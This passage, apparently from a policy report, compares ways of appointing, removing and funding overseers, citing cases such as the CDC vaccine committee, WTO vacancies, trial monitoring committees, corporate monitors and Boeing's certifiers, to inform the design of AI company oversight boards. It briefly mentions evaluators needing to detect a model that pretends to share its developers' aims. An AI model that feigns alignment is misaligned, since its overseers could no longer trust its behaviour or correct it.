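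Cook kept her seat while the case continued, but the Court did not decide whether the allegations, if true, would justify her removal. Justice Brett Kavanaugh stressed this in a separate opinion, according to The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Cooked Trump's Efforts to Remove Fed Board Member Lisa Cook*. A for-cause rule that does not define "cause" precisely can therefore leave a member unsure for a long time whether they can be removed. An oversight board's rule should specify whether conduct before the appointment counts, who establishes the facts and whether the member can keep voting during the dispute.

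The *Slaughter* ruling concerns the president's powers under the Constitution, so it does not affect a for-cause rule in a private trust agreement. It would matter if Congress created a regulator for AI companies. Fortune (2026) summarised the two rulings as meaning that presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will everywhere except the Fed. An AI company that wanted the regulator to leave it alone or slow down a competitor would then need to persuade only the president.

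Under Delaware corporate law, which governs Anthropic, shareholders can generally remove directors without cause unless the directors serve staggered terms or the company uses cumulative voting. A rule allowing removal only for cause is therefore easier to write for trustees than for the directors they elect.

### The dismissal of a whole vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on which vaccines Americans should get and when. Its terms are staggered, but in June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had long campaigned against vaccines, removed all 17 members and began to appoint his own.

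His department explained that without the dismissals, the administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028. As intended, staggered terms would have made a new government wait years for control of the committee, but they gave no protection against a secretary who could dismiss everyone at once.

The new members included vocal vaccine sceptics (Georgetown CCF, 2026). They voted to weaken the recommendations on COVID-19 vaccines and hepatitis B vaccines for newborns. In January 2026 the CDC also cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children.

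The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy found that Kennedy had probably broken a law that requires advisory committees to have a balanced membership. Murphy suspended the appointments of 13 new members, every vote the new committee had taken and the new childhood vaccine schedule, according to Groom Law Group.

The order gave the medical groups a partial victory, blocking the replacements because of how Kennedy had chosen them but not returning the dismissed members to their seats. The government appealed only the block on the 13 appointments, not the parts about the votes and the schedule. Its lawyers complained in the Justice Department's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026) that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system".

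Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, reports that the appeal judges seemed uneasy at a hearing on 6 October about the order blocking the appointments. The chief judge said it lacked an explanation of why the law allowed Murphy to do this. By then the committee had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings, because it had too few members to make decisions.

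A rule on who is eligible can therefore give outsiders grounds to challenge a packed board even if nothing protects members from dismissal. But Murphy's order came nine months after the dismissals, and the new committee met and voted in the meantime. An AI company could release several models during a similar delay. If the board is private, people outside the company might also have no right to sue.

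### How to disable a board without dismissing anyone

 

After Chang, the United States went on to block every new appointment to the WTO's Appellate Body, first under Donald Trump, who became president in 2017, and then under Joe Biden. As members' terms ended, nobody replaced them. By late 2019 only three of the seven members remained, and two of them finished their terms on 10 December. An appeal needs three members, so from that day the Appellate Body could not hear new appeals, even though the United States had not dismissed anyone.

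After a regional tribunal in southern Africa ruled against Zimbabwe's seizure of farms, the country's government had similarly blocked appointments and reappointments until the tribunal could no longer accept complaints. Larsson and colleagues trace both cases to the requirement for consensus. Half of the 24 courts in their review either require consensus to appoint judges or let individual governments appoint them directly.

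If a company must agree to each new board member, it could disable the board by refusing every candidate. On a five-member board with staggered five-year terms and a quorum of three, the third departure would leave two members, too few to decide anything. This would take between two and three years, or less if someone resigned, and the company could describe each refusal as a search for a better candidate.

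If the board can only object to releases, an empty board helps the company, because every release goes ahead when the board cannot meet. If the company needs the board's approval to release a model, it will want the seats filled quickly. At the WTO, vacancies helped whichever government had lost a case, because it could keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a court that no longer functioned.

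The statute of the European Union's top court keeps judges in office until their successors arrive. Under such a holdover rule, blocking appointments cannot shut down a court. But if a company must approve successors, it can end a holdover member's service whenever it likes by agreeing to a replacement, which puts that member in much the same position as someone the company can dismiss at will. A deadline after which someone else fills the seat avoids this problem, provided the company does not control that person.

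### Do single terms just shift the incentive to later jobs?

Members who cannot be reappointed may still want something from the company, such as another job. Stiansen points out that governments can reward loyal judges with other prestigious posts, and Larsson and colleagues note that judges who do not retire after a single term will need new work. The inequality should then also include the value of the future job a member might lose by dissenting.

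A job at the company that pays $300,000 a year more than the member's best alternative is worth an extra $1.2 million over four years. Dissent that lowers the chance of an offer by ten percentage points therefore costs the member an expected $120,000, the same as the risk of losing the seat in the first example. Such an offer is plausible, since Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went straight from Anthropic's trust to a senior post at the company.

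Judges at the European Court of Human Rights became less loyal to their governments after the reform ended reappointment, even though those governments could still help their later careers. The prospect of a later job therefore did not fully replace reappointment as an incentive. A new post is less certain than another term in the same seat, and harder for a government to promise years in advance.

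The prospect of a job in industry can even make an overseer tougher. A 2015 study by Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal examined 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. Those who later joined private law firms might have gone easy on companies to win favour with future employers, which should have weakened their results, or they might have fought harder to show their skill.

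The main results supported the second explanation. Lawyers who later joined private firms had, if anything, been more aggressive, on measures such as how much money they recovered and whether they named the chief executive as a defendant. However, further tests found some signs of leniency. The prospect of a job may also not have caused the difference, because talented lawyers may both win more cases and get more job offers.

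The finding probably applies less to trustees. A law firm that defends companies wants to hire a skilled opponent, and the lawyer usually hasn't brought cases against the firm itself. Trustees who join the company they oversaw go to work for the people they were judging. Managers may admire a trustee who asked hard questions, but they are less likely to hire one who tried to replace them.

A cooling-off period makes the job worth less. In the example above, a two-year ban would halve the value of a four-year job if the job still ended on the same date, so the cost of dissent would fall from $120,000 to $60,000. The company might also fill the post with someone else in the meantime. Since 2002, a similar American law has barred an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or a top financial officer worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year.

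The auditing rule has consequences for the company and its auditor as well as the person who changes jobs. An AI company could likewise promise in its charter not to hire or pay former board members for a set time. This would be easier to enforce than a promise by the members, because others can monitor the company's hiring more easily than a former member's private negotiations.

Deciding which employers a cooling-off period should cover is harder. A ban on working anywhere in the AI industry would deter many people who understand the technology from serving, and it would remove any incentive to impress other employers in the industry by doing the job well. A ban that covers only the overseen company leaves members free to join its competitors, so a member who hoped to work for one might be too harsh on the company. Paying members during the cooling-off period would reduce their loss of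 income, but the money should come from a fund that the company cannot withhold.

### The case for renewable terms

Renewal can also reward good work. A member who wants another term has a reason to read the documents, attend meetings and ask useful questions, and a board can quietly decline to renew someone who does none of these. Hermansen and Naurin describe renewable terms as the strongest means of holding judges accountable that rule-of-law democracies have accepted.

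The record of the European Union's top court gives this argument some support. *Shaping the Bench* found that governments considered both judges' ideology and their influence on the court's case law when deciding whether to reappoint them. Governments were more likely to keep the judges with the most impact when the court openly gave its most influential positions to selected judges. Most judges eligible for reappointment were reappointed. But governments weighed influence and ideology together, so they could have reason to replace an influential judge whose views they opposed.

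Single terms have other drawbacks. A court loses experienced judges when their terms end, and Larsson and colleagues suggest that this may give its permanent staff more influence. Good candidates may also be unwilling to interrupt a career for a post they cannot keep. Larsson and colleagues know of no studies that test either effect. Long, staggered terms reduce both problems, which is presumably why the European Court of Human Rights lengthened its terms when it ended reappointment.

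For an oversight board, the argument for renewal depends on whether whoever decides can judge members' effort separately from their decisions. The company being overseen sees how hard members work, but it also has a stake in what they decide and can describe a troublesome member as unproductive. Fellow members see the work too and have less reason to punish dissent, though they may be too polite to drop a friend. An outside body has neither problem but knows little about what happens in meetings.

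A board can deal with the most obvious idleness without letting anyone decide who stays, for example through a rule that automatically ends a member's service after a certain number of missed meetings. Such a rule would not catch members who attend every meeting without reading the papers, but nobody could use it as a pretext to remove a member whose scrutiny was unwelcome.

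## How does medicine choose the committees that review trials and drugs?

Drug companies choose some of the committees that check them. A company testing a drug usually appoints the committee that monitors the trial's results, and it can hire a commercial board to decide whether the trial may begin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets standards for both kinds of committee and can ask to see their records. It also appoints its own advisory committees, which recommend whether to approve a drug.

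In the table, the sponsor is the company or institution that initiates a trial.

| Body | Who appoints members | How long they serve | Who pays | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data monitoring committee | Usually the sponsor | Usually one trial | The sponsor | Nothing alone; it can advise the sponsor to stop a trial |
| Review board inside a hospital or university | The institution | The institution decides | The institution | Any study it reviews |
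| Commercial review board | The firm that runs the board | The firm decides | Usually the sponsor | Any study it reviews |
| FDA advisory committee | FDA | Up to four years | FDA | Nothing; it advises FDA |

The committees that FDA appoints have no binding power, while a board that the sponsor hires can keep a trial from starting.

### Committees that watch a trial's results

In many drug trials, neither the patients nor the sponsor knows who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. A data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians therefore compares the groups at intervals during the trial to check, for example, whether more patients are dying in one of them. It then advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial.

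A clinical trial's sponsor or steering committee generally appoints the members of its data monitoring committee, according to FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft meant to replace guidance from 2006. The sponsor also decides whether to follow the members' advice. FDA requires a data monitoring committee only for some emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, but it strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious illness.

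Several safeguards limit how the sponsor can use its power to appoint members. Members should have no other role in the trial and no ongoing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from their pay for serving. Before anyone analyses interim results, the members agree to a written charter that explains how the sponsor selected them and what they may recommend. They then compare the trial groups' results in closed sessions, which only they and the statistician presenting the data attend. The sponsor doesn't know these results, so it can't press the members about bad ones.

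The FDA can ask for the committee's charter in advance and its records and data later. If the committee recommends a change because of serious harm, the sponsor must investigate whether the drug was responsible and report to the FDA if there is a reasonable possibility that it was. A sponsor that ignores the recommendation may have to justify that decision to the FDA, which will also decide whether the sponsor can sell the drug.

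*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, an international guideline on what trial plans should contain, defines independent committee members as people who take no part in running the trial and whom nobody involved in it can unfairly influence. The definition does not depend on who appointed them.

The sponsor can still shape the committee when it screens candidates. The FDA advises sponsors to check for "intellectual" conflicts of interest as well as financial ones, because people with strong views about a treatment may not judge the data fairly. In principle this excludes enthusiasts as well as critics, but a sponsor will probably notice a critic's bias sooner. An AI company with a similar rule could reject most of the researchers who have publicly criticised it.

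Strict rules on financial ties can also make it harder to recruit experts. Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, points out that the more scientists know about a field, the more likely they are to have some connection with any study in it. Four drug companies that shared a committee for a set of safety studies had this problem, since all four had long worked with many of the leading experts. *A joint industry-sponsored data monitoring committee model* describes how the companies had a contractor pay the members and deal with candidates, which reduced the influence of any one company. The companies later thought they could also have let the contractor or a professional body find the candidates.

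Most of the evidence that sponsors put pressure on these committees is anecdotal. Cytel, a firm that provides statistical services for trials, says that before 2006 sponsors often tried to make their own employees members, or to have them sit in on meetings with access to the unblinded results. The chair of the committee that monitored a large trial of the painkiller Vioxx owned stock in Merck, the drug's maker. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The chair's stock made the committee's decision to let the trial continue harder to defend, though it does not prove that the chair favoured Merck. The FDA's draft advice would now keep such a person off the committee.

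A committee usually disbands when its trial ends, so members have no term to renew. But a large drug company runs many trials and can invite cooperative members to join another committee. Some sponsors now use a single committee for a whole series of trials, which makes each appointment worth more to the member.

### Boards that approve research on people

Congress required institutional review boards for federally funded medical research in 1974, after the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. A board has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. It can approve a study, demand changes or reject it. Trials of experimental drugs and devices cannot legally start without a board's approval, and the board must review riskier studies again at least once a year.

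Most review boards belong to the university or hospital where the research takes place, but a sponsor can often use a commercial board instead. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that universities ran 56% of the roughly 2,300 boards in the United States, while boards unconnected to any research institution made up 2%. Yet that 2% reviewed 48% of the drug research in the FDA's data in 2021, up from 25% in 2012, although the pandemic may have temporarily reduced the universities' share. Two firms backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of these unconnected boards' work.

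GAO calls the outside boards "independent" because they do not belong to an organisation that conducts or sponsors research, but most still depend on sponsors for income. Three experts told GAO that for-profit boards may be more inclined to approve a study, and to do so quickly, to satisfy a client.

University boards have a different conflict, because the university wants the research money and members may be judging their colleagues' work. GAO cites a 2015 survey of academic board members in which a quarter of those with a conflict of interest had voted on a study that the conflict affected.

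Commercial boards approve studies much faster. In GAO's small sample, two of them took about three weeks to approve a study, while two boards at research institutions took about 18 weeks. Commercial boards meet more often and have more staff, while university boards rely largely on unpaid members with other jobs, so the faster approvals do not show that commercial boards are more lenient. Both kinds of board try to keep financial interests out of their decisions. Five of the six commercial boards in the sample barred members who worked on the business side, and four of the five institutional boards barred members who raised research funds.

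### The fake device and the fake board

In 2008, GAO investigators invented a medical device company and a device that was supposed to help women heal after surgery. They sent three commercial boards a plan for testing it on people, along with a forged medical licence and a fictitious researcher's CV (Kutz 2009, *Human Subjects Research*). The device matched several of the FDA's examples of products that pose a significant risk.

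One board unanimously approved the study after asking for simpler language in the consent form. Its minutes describe the device as "probably very safe". The board accepted a false claim that FDA had already cleared the device, which it could have checked in FDA's online database. The other two boards asked searching questions and did not approve the plan. A member of one called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three boards questioned the forged licence or the CV.

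The investigators also invented a review board, registered it with the US health department and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired. The department had three employees to process about 300 registrations and 300 related applications a month. These employees did not check whether the information was true.

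Two of the three real boards refused to approve a dangerous study from a paying client, so hiring a board does not guarantee its approval. But the investigators picked boards that required little initial paperwork, and three boards are too few to show how often commercial boards fail. The investigators also did not test any university boards, which might have done no better.

ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identifies the board that approved the device as Coast IRB. After its approval of the device was exposed, Coast agreed to stop accepting new studies of FDA-regulated products, and by April 2009 it had announced that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. The risk to its reputation gives a board a reason to be careful only if someone is likely to discover its mistakes.

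### Can a sponsor keep trying boards until one agrees?

If one board rejects a study, the sponsor may be able to submit it to another. Suppose each board would mistakenly approve one dangerous study in ten. A sponsor that tries up to three boards then has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of getting a dangerous study approved, and one that tries up to six has a 47% chance. These figures assume that the boards make mistakes independently. If they tend to miss the same dangers, trying more of them helps the sponsor less.

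The GAO investigators' fake company could have started its trial with one board's approval, even though two others had refused. It is unclear how often real sponsors turn to another board after a refusal. In 2002 FDA considered requiring sponsors to tell a board about earlier boards' decisions, but it dropped the idea in 2006 after concluding that the problem was not big enough to justify a rule. That conclusion is only weakly reassuring, because rejections are hard to trace when nobody has to disclose them.

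Since 2020, studies that the US health department funds at several institutions have generally had to use one review board for all sites. This avoids repeating the same review at every site, but the choice of board matters more because a study no longer has to satisfy each site's own board.

A company that runs its own advisory board can change overseers even more easily. Axon, for example, set up a new council after most of its ethics board resigned.

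### What inspectors can check

The FDA inspected review boards an average of 133 times a year between 2010 and 2021, reaching about 13% of the organisations that run them. The health department's Office for Human Research Protections completed about seven inspections a year, though these were more thorough.

The FDA found violations at its most serious level in 4% of its inspections, and in 7% of those at outside boards. The most common problems in its warnings were poor minutes and missing written procedures. It restricted the work of eight boards over the whole period, for example by stopping them from approving new studies.

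Inspectors can check that a board kept records, had enough members present and excluded people with conflicts of interest, but they have a much harder time judging whether it made good decisions. GAO found that neither agency had assessed how well review boards protect people, partly because there is no validated way to measure this.

### Committees that the regulator appoints

The FDA's advisory committees consist mainly of outside scientists and doctors, who vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The drug's sponsor doesn't choose the members or pay them for serving, but many have consulted or given paid talks for drug companies, or owned shares in them.

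*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It compared members' votes with their reported financial interests and expressed the differences as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1.49 means the odds of a vote for the sponsor were 49% higher than for a member with no ties. The last column of the table converts each ratio into a probability, assuming a member with no ties is equally likely to vote either way.

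| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of a vote for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

Committee members with ties to several competing firms may be less biased because they do not depend on any one of them. A drug's failure may even help another company that pays them. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (Milbank Quarterly, 2016) reports that members who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties.

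Chance could explain the gap between the ratios of 1.49 and 1.16, so the contrast is less certain than it looks. The large effect for the sponsor's own advisers may also come from selection rather than money, because a company is likely to invite scientists who already think well of its products, much as companies recruit favourable stock analysts as directors. Either way, having advised an AI company would be a warning sign in a candidate for its oversight board.

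Other studies found that conflicts of interest matter less. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, found only a weak link between conflicts and voting. Excluding the members with conflicts would not have changed the majority at any meeting. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reports similar research. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest* found no link in 476 votes on the committee for gastrointestinal drugs, but members had ties to the sponsor in only 33 of those votes, too few to reveal a modest bias.

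These results are compatible with Pham-Kanter's. A conflict of interest can sway one member without changing the committee's decision if most of the other members have none. At the median meeting in Pham-Kanter's data, about 13% of attendees had a conflict. But on a board of three or five trustees, one biased member can easily hold the deciding vote.

Rules on personal payments also do not cover some ties to industry. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied committee members who represent patients and the public. At 38% of 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group funded by drug companies. At 11% of meetings, the group's donors included the sponsor of the drug under review. The study did not test whether these ties affected votes.

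Appointment by a regulator keeps the sponsor from choosing the members, but it gives the regulator considerable control. FDA can add temporary voting members for a particular meeting, and it decides whether to consult a committee at all. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* reports that FDA referred 55% of the drugs it approved to a committee in 2010 but only 6% in 2021. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval and colleagues, 2023) found that FDA usually followed its committees' advice, but that when they disagreed, FDA was more often the one favouring approval. A government can also replace the members, as it did with the CDC's vaccine committee. Secure terms are of little use to an oversight board that can review only what others send it if they don't send the difficult cases.

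### What a voluntary AI board lacks

A drug company has a commercial reason to appoint a credible monitoring committee, because it needs the FDA to trust the trial's results. An obviously biased committee could cast doubt on years of expensive work. In the United States, an AI company generally does not need a regulator's permission to release a model, so a weak oversight board will not keep its product off the market, though a credible one may improve its reputation.

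The law also gives medical committees support that voluntary AI boards lack. A sponsor cannot skip the review board and must report certain serious harms to FDA, which can inspect the board and restrict its work. An AI company decides for itself whether to have a board and which decisions to send to it, and the board's warnings may never leave the company. Usually no agency examines how the company's overseers reach their decisions. OpenAI is a partial exception, because state attorneys general can enforce the conditions they set for its restructuring.

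These supports make it plausible that a committee can check the sponsor that appointed it. This is unproven, because no experiment like the one on Gujarat's pollution auditors has compared monitoring committees chosen by sponsors with committees chosen by someone else. Sponsors may also accept a recommendation to stop a trial more easily than an AI company would accept a delay, since a drug that harms patients is unlikely to win approval anyway.

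An AI company could copy some of medicine's safeguards without a new law. Before testing a model, it could agree with its board on which results would count against release, so that neither side could change the criteria after seeing the results. It could also have outside testers report straight to the board. An AI company's overseers usually learn about a model's dangers from the managers who want to release it, whereas a clinical trial's monitoring committee sees comparisons that the sponsor has not seen.

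## How can a company take part in choosing its overseer without controlling the choice?

A company can suggest candidates for its overseer, comment on them or object to one, as long as someone else makes the final choice and the company can't keep rejecting candidates until it gets the one it wants. American prosecutors and British regulators give companies roles like these. Boeing's role grew until it selected the engineers who certified its aircraft on the government's behalf. Six AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, but their agreement doesn't require anyone else to approve the auditors they pick.

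### Why give the company a role at all?

A company often knows better than officials do which candidates are competent. Few people have tested an advanced AI model for dangerous abilities, and many of them have worked for or with the companies that build such models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise among its requirements for evaluators, including knowledge of how tests can go wrong, for instance when a model pretends to share its developers' aims.

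Overseers also need to see confidential information. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It has therefore begun to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. A company can fairly object to an evaluator who also works for a competitor or has poor computer security.

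A hostile overseer may also learn less, because managers who expect unfair treatment can answer only the exact question asked and send everything through lawyers. If the oversight is voluntary, the company can refuse to take part.

Finally, the authority may choose badly if nobody can object. In 2007 Chris Christie, then the chief federal prosecutor in New Jersey, picked the firm of his former boss, former US attorney general John Ashcroft, to monitor the medical device maker Zimmer. Zimmer expected to pay the firm between $28 million and $52 million. After public criticism, the Justice Department wrote rules for choosing monitors.

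None of these reasons requires letting the company decide. The company can suggest names if it knows who is competent. If it is worried about protecting its secrets, it can object to a particular conflict of interest and let someone else judge the objection.

### Prosecutors pick from the company's list

When a company settles a criminal case, the Justice Department sometimes requires it to pay for a corporate monitor, an outsider who checks for a few years whether the company is keeping its promises. The department's Criminal Division normally selects the monitor in four steps.

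1. The company proposes three candidates, says which it prefers and certifies that they have no conflicts of interest.
2. The prosecutors interview the candidates and recommend one.
3. A standing committee and the head of the division review the recommendation.
4. The Deputy Attorney General's office approves or rejects the choice.

If the department rejects the candidates, the company proposes more. It must also observe a cooling-off period before hiring the monitor. The department extended this period from two years to three in 2023.

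The list matters more under some procedures than others. Suppose 20 qualified candidates are ranked from 1 (most lenient) to 20 (strictest). The company wants a lenient monitor, the authority wants a strict one, and both know the ranking.

| Procedure | Who gets the job |
|---|---|
| Company names three, authority picks one | Number 3 |
| Authority rejects that list and picks from a second list of three | Number 6 |
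| Someone draws a name at random | Number 10 or 11, on average |
| Authority names six, company strikes one | Number 19 |

The authority makes the final choice in the first two cases but still ends up with someone lenient. Rejecting a list helps only a little, and each rejection takes time. Real companies have reason to be more careful than this, because prosecutors may trust a company less after receiving a list of weak candidates, and they can still bring charges if it breaks the settlement. Prosecutors also want competence more than strictness.

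The department planned to use a version of the last procedure for Boeing. Under a 2024 plea agreement over fraud involving the 737 MAX, the government would have chosen six candidates and Boeing could have ruled out one. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the agreement that December, partly because it required the department to consider diversity when choosing the monitor and gave the court too small a role. In 2025 the department agreed to drop the prosecution under a new deal that required Boeing to hire a compliance consultant instead of accepting a monitor.

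In May 2025, Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Criminal Division, issued a new policy on monitors in which he largely kept the selection process but told prosecutors to impose monitors less readily. They must consider whether another regulator already supervises the company and whether a monitor's benefits justify the cost. The policy also caps monitors' fees and requires them to work within an approved budget. Companies had complained for years about monitors who kept expanding their own work, so there was a case for limits. But a monitor who finds an unexpected problem may now have to ask for more money to investigate it.

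In 2025 the department also ended some monitorships ahead of schedule, including those at the commodities trader Glencore. A company that cannot dismiss its monitor can still persuade the authority to do so.

### The company hires, but the regulator must approve

British financial regulators can order a bank or other financial firm to pay for a report by a "skilled person", usually an accounting, law or consulting firm. The regulator sends the firm a notice describing what the report must cover. The firm then normally picks a reviewer from a panel the regulator has already vetted, and the regulator approves or rejects the choice. If the regulator doesn't trust the firm to choose, it can nominate or appoint the reviewer itself.

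The firm usually signs the reviewer's contract, but the contract must let the reviewer talk directly to the regulator and report serious concerns. If the firm wants to replace the reviewer, the regulator has to approve the new one too.

The Financial Conduct Authority used this power in 2014 to have the consulting firm Promontory review how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. Promontory found widespread inappropriate treatment. The regulator refused to publish the full report, and a parliamentary committee published it in 2018. It is encouraging that Promontory was willing to criticise a large bank, but we can't tell from one case how often reviewers soften their findings.

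Without such safeguards, a bank that hires its own reviewer can influence what regulators are told. Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi hired the accounting firm PwC to review payments that might have broken American sanctions. In a draft report, PwC said it would have used a different approach had it known about the bank's instructions to strip certain details from payment messages. The bank objected, and PwC removed the statement before the report went to regulators. In 2014 PwC paid $25 million to settle with New York's financial regulator and accepted a two-year ban on some consulting work there.

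Approval of the reviewer might not have prevented this, because PwC was a respectable choice. The bank had influence because it was the client and saw the draft first. Requiring drafts to go to the regulator and the company at the same time would address that more directly than a stricter test for candidates.

Reviewers on the panel still compete for clients, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did before they were assigned at random, and this can make them lenient. The regulator can discourage leniency by removing lenient firms from the panel or making more of the appointments itself.

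### An independent panel appoints

The Leveson inquiry examined the British press after journalists at the *News of the World* hacked people's phones. Its 2012 report recommended a new press regulator and tried to keep newspapers and politicians from choosing the regulator's board. An independent panel would appoint the chair and other members. A substantial majority of the panel would have no ties to the press, but at least one panel member would have current experience of the press, and no more than one could be a serving editor.

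The board itself would have an independent majority and some members who knew the industry. Serving editors, members of the House of Commons and government ministers could not join. Newspapers could therefore contribute their knowledge without having enough votes to choose who judged them. Thomson Reuters similarly has only a minority of seats on the committee that nominates its trustees.

Most large newspaper publishers instead set up their own regulator, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which began work in 2014. Its procedure looks similar. An appointments panel with an independent majority appoints a board of twelve. Seven members, including the chair, are independent, and the other five have experience in the industry.

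The main differences lie outside the panel. The publishers designed IPSO and control the company that funds it and has a say in its rules. IPSO has never applied to the Press Recognition Panel, a body created to check regulators against criteria based on Leveson's. It has commissioned outside reviews of its work but picked the reviewers itself. In 2013 the Media Standards Trust, a charity that campaigned for press reform, judged that the plans for IPSO met only 12 of 38 Leveson recommendations.

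IPSO can fine a publisher up to £1 million but fined nobody in its first ten years. It has, however, upheld many complaints and forced newspapers to print corrections. The absence of fines may mean that newspapers behaved well enough to avoid them, or that the board was reluctant to punish the companies that pay for it.

A rival regulator, Impress, won official recognition in 2016, but no major national newspaper has joined it. A 2013 law could have made publishers outside a recognised regulator pay both sides' legal costs, even in cases they won. The government never brought that part into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024. Without that pressure, publishers were free to choose a regulator they had designed over one they distrusted. An AI company in the same position would probably do the same, so it may take a law, or at least a commercial incentive, to get companies to accept a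 demanding appointment process.

### How Boeing came to choose its own certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' employees do some of its certification work because it has too few engineers to check every part of every design. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that ending this delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

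Under the older system, Boeing paid these engineers, but the FAA appointed each one and they dealt directly with FAA staff. A rule issued in 2005 allowed the agency to authorise a whole company instead. Boeing received this authorisation in 2009 and began to select the engineers itself. They then reported to managers in a special Boeing unit, which the FAA supervised. The Transportation Department's inspector general warned in 2011 that the change reduced the FAA's role in approving the people who acted on its behalf.

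Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The US House transportation committee investigated for 18 months. Its 2020 report described a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the certification engineers who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

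The committee also found that engineers working for the FAA had kept quiet about dangers they knew of. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. At least four of the engineers knew of the result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. An international group of aviation regulators had separately reported signs of undue pressure in 2019.

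It is hard to say how much the change in selection contributed. Boeing employed the engineers under both systems, so their careers always depended on the company. Boeing also misled the FAA about MCAS, and the FAA made mistakes too. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was basically sound. But moving selection and day-to-day supervision into the company removed two ways FAA staff might have noticed an engineer under pressure.

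Congress changed the system in December 2020. Companies like Boeing still select the people who do this work, but since 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new one. The law also bans managers from interfering with the engineers and protects the engineers' right to talk directly to the FAA.

The approval rule doesn't protect engineers once they are in the job. A panel of experts set up under the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced the opportunity for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoff decisions. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing, partly because an employee had allegedly pressed one of the engineers to sign off a 737 MAX that didn't meet standards so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The engineer had refused at first, which suggests that some engineers resist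 the pressure.

### Who picks the AI companies' new auditors?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in September 2026 to voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure any problems get fixed.

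The companies agreed on 3 December to hire the auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Each company picks its own auditor. The wording quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) requires each company to "partner with" an auditor but does not require a government body to approve the choice.

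The accord's published terms don't specify who can dismiss an auditor either. By default, the company that signed the auditor's contract can end it under its terms or decline to renew it.

| Overseer | Who proposes | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| US corporate monitor | Company | Justice Department | Company |
| UK skilled person | Usually the company | Regulator | Company |
| IPSO's board | Appointments panel | Appointments panel | Publishers |
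| Boeing's certification engineers, 2009–2021 | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing |
| Boeing's new certification engineers since 2022 | Boeing | FAA | Boeing |
| AI auditor under the accord | Company | Company | Company, unless others fund it |

The comparison with Boeing is unfair to the auditors in one respect, because they work for separate firms with other clients and reputations to protect, while Boeing's engineers depended on one employer for their whole income. But the engineers were checking designs against detailed federal rules. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so a firm could help design a company's safety controls and then audit them. Desai's own firm sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favoured accredited auditors, but the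 accord does leave these points undefined.

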